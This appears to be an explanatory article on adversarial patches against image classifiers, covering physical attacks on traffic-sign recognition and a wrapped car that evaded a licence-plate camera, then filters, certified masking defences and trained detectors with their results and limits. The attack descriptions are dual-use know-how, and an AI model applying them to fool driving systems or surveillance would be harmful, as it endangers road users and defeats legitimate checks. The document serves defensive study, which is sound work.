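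Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a false sign appear. If a picture passes for a stop sign in 20% of frames, the probability that it does so at least once in 20 independent frames is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested attacks of this second kind. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but a car recognises as a road sign. An attacker could print them on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. In physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, the pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average. On two commercial systems, with two types of sign, they succeeded 97% of the time.

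An attack that gets a picture classified as a road sign counts only if people don't see a sign in it too. Otherwise, the picture is closer to a counterfeit sign than to an adversarial patch. In a user study, 68% of participants mistook pictures made with an earlier method for genuine signs, often because the pictures still contained the word "STOP" or a number.

The difference between 6.67% and 97% fits the memory explanation, but the two studies used different attacks and different tests. Poor transfer could also explain much of the difference, because the attackers had no access to the cars' networks, and Ma and colleagues argue that older attacks, which adjust individual pixels, fit their surrogate models too closely. A fair comparison would use one method to make both a hiding attack and a false sign, then test both on the same car.

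### A patterned Toyota and a licence-plate camera

In August 2026, cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen tested a patterned car at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. He and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read licence plates and identify vehicles (TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, 2026). Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective.

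According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*, a Flock camera recorded a wrapped Toyota Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car. This is a case of detection, since the wrap was meant to keep the software from detecting a car at all. The wrap also covered the whole vehicle rather than a small patch of it.

Both reports rely on Swearingen's account of a single public test, and Donut Media had not yet released its video when they appeared. Neither gives a success rate or a result for the same car without the wrap. Swearingen also reports patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried, and about 31 million earlier tests. Those figures come from the search for a pattern and don't measure how often a wrapped car would escape a camera on the street.

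### How far digital rates predict physical ones

Digital fooling rates predict physical ones fairly well when the network stays the same and the camera has a good view. Yuan and Zhang's digital prediction was about six percentage points too high over all views. Even then, an average can hide large differences between attacks. In the 2016 eyeglass study, impersonation succeeded in every digital trial on the two networks later used in physical tests. The researchers then tried six impersonations with printed frames. Four worked in 88% to 100% of photographs, but the other two worked in only 16%, so the average was 68%.

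Printing seems to weaken a patch less than using it on a system it wasn't made for. Ji and colleagues' rings lost roughly 20 points when printed and tested on the network they were made for, and another 27 to 35 points on the other classifiers. In the commercial test of hiding attacks, the published rates were almost useless for predicting the results. Most of the attacks failed completely, and the few that succeeded worked only on one sign and one car.

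A printed patch can fool a classifier more often than it did in a digital test, because the test fixes the patch's size in the image and moving a camera closer increases it. If a sticker covers 2% of the image, as in the test, halving the camera's distance makes it cover 8%.

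## Defences that filter, mask or certify

The simplest defences try to find a patch and weaken it before the image reaches the classifier. They rely on differences between neighbouring pixels, which are far sharper in most optimised patches than in most of an ordinary photograph.

### Filters for busy regions

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, describe a filter that works in three steps:

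1. Measure how steeply the image changes at each pixel and rescale the results so that they run from 0 to 1. Call this value g.
2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels. Where a block's average g is no more than 0.1, set g to zero.
3. Multiply every pixel value by 1 − λg, or by 0 if that is negative. The strongest setting has λ = 2.3.

A pixel with a value of 0.9 and a g of 0.3 becomes 0.9 × (1 − 2.3 × 0.3) = 0.28, and any pixel with a g above 0.43 turns black. Smooth parts of the image stay unchanged.

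Naseer and colleagues tested the filter with Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using *LaVAN* patches placed near the border. The table gives the share of all images classified correctly.

| | No patch | 42×42 (2%) | 52×52 (3%) | 60×60 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| With filter | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |

The filter seemed to remove almost all of the threat while lowering clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Digital watermarking, another filter from 2018, blanks out the area with the most influence on the network's output. With that filter, Inception v3 was more accurate on images with a 42×42 patch (67.7%) than on clean ones (52.8%). When there is no patch, the most influential area is usually the object itself, so the filter blanks out the object.

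Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) retested both filters in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first with patches made for the network alone and then with patches optimised against the filter and network together. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image.

| Filter | Patches made for | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | Network alone | 78% | 75% | 71% |
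| Local gradients smoothing | Network and filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Network alone | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Network and filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had also tried an attack that took their filter into account, and it succeeded on only 18% of 1,000 images. Some of the difference arises because their attack aimed for a chosen label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label. Their attack's weaker search probably explains some of the rest.

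A low fooling rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attack doesn't account for it. Such an attack optimises the patch against the network alone, but the patch is then tested on the filter and network together, so the test is closer to a transfer test than to a white-box attack.

### Proofs instead of attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given size can change the answer on a given image, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone has searched for a patch. Chiang and colleagues produced the first certified defence against patches using interval bound propagation, which treats every pixel under the patch as a range from 0 to 1 and every other pixel as fixed, then computes the range of each value in the next layer.

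Suppose a value in the first layer is 3a − 2b, where a and b are pixels between 0 and 1. If the patch covers a but not b, and b is 0.5, the value must lie between −1 and 2. The same calculation bounds the values in each later layer, ending with the logits. The proof succeeds for that patch position if the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit.

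The calculation has to cover every patch position, and a 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions on a 32×32 image. The ranges also tend to be much too wide because the method treats values as if they could all reach their extremes at once. A network usually needs special training before the proof succeeds on many images.

*PatchGuard* (2021, unrelated to the 2025 anomaly detector of the same name) uses a network with small receptive fields, which limit how many cells of the final feature map a patch can affect. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive fields are so large that a patch can affect most of the cells. Patches covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images.

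Suppose instead that a network has one cell every 8 pixels and each cell depends on only 17×17 pixels. A 32×32 patch can then affect 6×6 = 36 cells, about 5% of the 26×26 = 676 cells for a 224×224 image.

Limiting the number of cells a patch can affect isn't enough by itself, because a few cells with very large values can still dominate the average. An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, capped each cell's contribution. *PatchGuard* instead leaves cells with abnormally strong evidence out of the sum. This removes an attacker's large values, and small ones can't outweigh the other cells. Since the number of affected cells has a known limit, the defender can work out the worst case for each image and prove that the right label wins.

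The drawback is that each cell receives information from too little of the picture. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) put the best clean accuracy of earlier certified defences on ImageNet at around 55%, compared with 80–90% for the best undefended networks. They add that training with interval bounds takes so much computation that the method works only for small networks and low-resolution images.

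### Double masking

PatchCleanser can use any image classifier, because it changes only the images that the classifier receives. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, records the classifier's answer, moves the mask and repeats. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, for at least one to hide the whole patch wherever it is. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which one. A second round of masking solves this problem:

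1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify the image again each time.
3. If all the answers for one of these first masks agree with its original answer, return that label.
4. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority label.

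The method can be worked through on an "image" of nine pixels in a row, with a patch two pixels wide. Four masks of three pixels each are enough:

| Mask | Pixels it hides | Patch positions it hides completely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–2 and 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4 and 4–5 |
| C | 5–7 | 5–6 and 6–7 |
| D | 7–9 | 7–8 and 8–9 |

To certify an image of a dog, the defender checks the classifier's predictions on the clean image under each of the four masks alone and under each of the six pairs. All ten predictions must be "dog".

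Now an attacker places a patch on pixels 3–4. Only mask B hides all of it. With B in place, the image is identical to the clean image under B, so the answer must be "dog". The attacker may control the other three answers. Suppose they are "toaster" for A and D, and "cat" for C. "Toaster" is the majority, so the defence checks B and C:

| First mask | Its answer | Add A | Add B | Add C | Add D | Result |
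|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | Return "dog" |
| C | cat | anything | dog | cat | anything | Reject "cat" |

Every answer in the first row comes from an image without patch pixels, and the certificate already guarantees that those answers are "dog". In the second row, adding B hides the patch, so at least one answer is "dog" and the row can't be unanimously "cat".

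The same reasoning proves the general case. Assume that the classifier gives the right label to the clean image under every single mask and every pair. The defence can return a label in only three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

- **All first-round answers agree.** One of them comes from the mask that hides the patch, and that answer is right, so they all are.
- **A minority answer passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right label. If all the answers agree, they must agree on that label.
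- **The defence falls back on the majority.** If the majority were wrong, the mask hiding the patch would have given a minority answer. That answer would have passed the second round, and the defence would already have returned it.

The proof holds for any pattern on the patch, however the attacker found it, so it covers attackers who know the classifier's weights and every detail of the defence.

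For real images, the defender chooses how many masks to use. With k masks along a side of n pixels and a patch p pixels wide, the spacing and mask width are

spacing s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

mask width = p + s − 1

A 32×32 patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image. With six masks per side, the masks are spaced 33 pixels apart and each measures 64×64, four times the patch's area. These 36 masks give 666 single masks and pairs to check. Using fewer masks reduces the number of checks but requires larger masks, which are more likely to hide the object. With three per side, there are 45 checks, but each mask measures 96×96 and covers 18% of the image.

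In 2021, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels was 62.1%, meaning that it would classify at least that share of the test images correctly whatever the patch looked like and wherever it was.

### One round of masks instead of two

In the worst case, PatchCleanser's computation grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses only one round of masking, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them hide any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

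The table gives their results for ImageNet and a 2% patch, together with the figures they list for other defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Greedy Cutout, vision transformer | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

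CertMask has the highest figure, but its proof is incomplete. In the extended version of the paper, Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems about where to put the masks and how many are needed, but none of the theorems shows that the vote returns the right label when a patch is present.

In the four-mask example, only one mask hides each patch position, so k is 1. The answers were "toaster", "dog", "cat" and "toaster". The most common answer, "toaster", is wrong, and "dog" and "cat" each appear once, so the rule can't identify the correct label. PatchCleanser needs its second round to handle such cases. A larger k does not remove the problem, since the attacker may be able to make a wrong label appear k times too.

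The saving in computation is also smaller than it sounds. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48×48 masks and a k of 6. By their formula, this requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, with one prediction for each. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 predictions when they all agree and at most 666 different predictions when they don't.

Greedy Cutout, which trains PatchCleanser's classifier on partly covered images, therefore has the best fully proven result in the table, at 64.9%. This is less than three percentage points above the 2021 figure.

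Training matters much more for some kinds of image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test images. The masks often hid the symbol in the middle of the sign, and a 30 sign without its digits looks like an 80 sign. On a smaller network, the error rate with a single mask rose from about 3% when the mask was near the edge to 50–59% when it was over the centre.

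Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, especially masks near the centre. Certified accuracy on ResNet-50 rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy under the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they attacked the images with real patches made for the undefended network, 85.7% of the answers were still right. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack must therefore be between 60.0% and 85.7%. For the normally trained network, the range is 4.8% to 74.6%.

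### Certifying a warning

One round of masks is enough for a weaker guarantee. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly with any one of the masks applied. If a patch then causes a wrong label, applying the mask that hides the patch will restore the right one. The system can raise an alarm when the two labels differ, but it can't determine which is correct.

Earlier masking detectors could certify an image only if the classifier gave the right label under every mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this condition with a method called HiCert. HiCert raises a warning if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, or if the classifier's confidence in any masked version's label is below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every wrong label under a mask has confidence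 below that threshold.

Suppose HiCert uses a confidence threshold of 0.8 on an image of a "speed limit 50" sign. Without a patch, the classifier predicts "50" under masks A, C and D, but "100" with a confidence of 0.6 under B. An attacker then puts a patch in the area that B hides and makes the classifier predict "100" for the whole image and under every mask. The labels agree, but B hides the patch, so the confidence under B is still 0.6. This is below the threshold, so HiCert raises a warning. If the attacker puts the patch under one of the other masks instead, the prediction under that mask is still "50" and the labels disagree.

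On ImageNet with a 2% patch, HiCert's certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points below its clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for the best earlier detector. HiCert's results aren't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because HiCert certifies only that the system will warn about a wrong label.

Certifying more images can also mean more false alarms. The clean speed limit sign in the example would trigger a warning, since mask B changes its label. With a threshold of 1, the system would both certify and warn about every image. A user therefore needs to know how many clean images pass without a warning. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can also add patches that trigger constant warnings, which is a serious problem for a machine with no human to take over.

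### Images that already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system doesn't know whether an image is clean or what its correct label is. It can check whether the image keeps its predicted label under every pair of masks. However, if a patch has changed the prediction, the image will always fail this check, because the mask over the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser may well recover the correct label for such an image, but it can't certify that label.

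If an image fails the two-mask check, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for a first mask after which no two further masks change the answer, and returns that answer. It also issues a certificate if no three further masks change the answer. The extra mask is necessary because the proof has to cover an attacker who adds another patch to an image that already has one.

The table compares MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The last column gives the share of clean images for which the method returns the right label with a certificate, both for the image itself and for every version of it with one patch.

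| Method | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified with or without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 (2.0%) | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32×32 (2.0%) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The stronger guarantee is harder to meet, especially for larger patches. MRCert requires the prediction to stay the same under up to four masks at a time, which together can hide a large part of the image.

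Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. When a 32×32 patch caused the undefended classifier to mislabel an image, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate 24.8% of the time, and PatchCURE never did. But PatchCURE returned the right label more often overall, on 62.2% of the images compared with 49.0% for MRCert. The better choice depends on whether the user needs to know which answers are safe.

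Even then, a certificate guarantees only that the defence would have given the same label without the patch. If the classifier would have mislabelled the clean image, MRCert may certify the wrong label.

### Detectors trained on known patches

A detector can also learn from examples what patches look like. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), an AISTATS conference paper, tested this with the ten *ImageNet-Patch* patches. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to separate clean images from patched ones, using features from a VGG16 or a vision transformer. They trained each detector on one patch, then tested it on new images with the same patch, on images with the other nine, and on both kinds with random noise added.

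The table gives the average share of clean and patched images that a linear classifier labelled correctly. The classifier used VGG16 features for the seen patches and transformer features for the unseen ones, the better choice in each case. COCO is another collection of photographs.

| Patch in the test | Noise | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | No | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Seen in training | Yes | 94.9% | 95.9% |
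| Unseen | No | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Unseen | Yes | 71% | 74% |

The AdaBoost classifier was even more accurate on seen patches without noise, at 99.0% and 99.3%, but it was among the classifiers that lost the most accuracy on unseen patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high figures can create a false sense of security. On unseen patches, the detectors misclassified about a quarter of the images. Guessing would misclassify half if clean and patched images were equally common, so the detectors had learned something general about patches.

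The unseen patches were also a fairly easy test. All ten patches come from the same procedure and the same three surrogate networks, so they probably resemble each other more than patches from different attackers would. None was designed to evade a detector, and the 2018 filters also looked effective when tested on patches that weren't designed to evade them.

Adding noise made the patches more effective as well as harder to detect. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the patches alone made VGG-16 predict the target label 11.7% of the time, and adding noise raised this to about 39%. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the rate rose from 0.7% to between 4% and 6%. Noise alone would seldom produce one particular label, so the increase must come from the combination of patch and noise.

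### What a certificate assumes and costs

A certificate holds only for patches up to the size the defender assumed. This is a particular problem for printed stickers, which can exceed that size in the image when the camera moves closer. The defender can assume a larger patch, but then needs larger masks and can certify fewer images.

A certificate depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. One against a 32×32 square covers any shape that fits inside the square, but not a 100×10 strip, even though the strip has slightly fewer pixels. Xiang and colleagues' method can allow for other shapes, but only with masks designed to hide them.

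These guarantees also assume a certain number of patches. A guarantee against one patch can fail against two small stickers placed far apart, since no single mask hides both. PatchCleanser can handle more patches by using more masks at a time, but the guarantee quickly becomes hard to achieve. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or larger.

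Certifying an image takes more computation than classifying it. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions to classify an image when they all agree, so a car that examined 30 frames a second would need at least 1,080 predictions a second. Certification takes all 666 predictions, which is why Saxena and colleagues tested only 2,000 of the 12,630 available road signs. Certifying the ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

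Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular set of test images. A figure of 62.1% gives no guarantee for the other 37.9%, though the defence may still classify some of them correctly under attack. The figure also doesn't guarantee anything about a new photograph. It is a good estimate for new photographs only if they resemble the test set, and it can fall far when they don't, as the road signs show.
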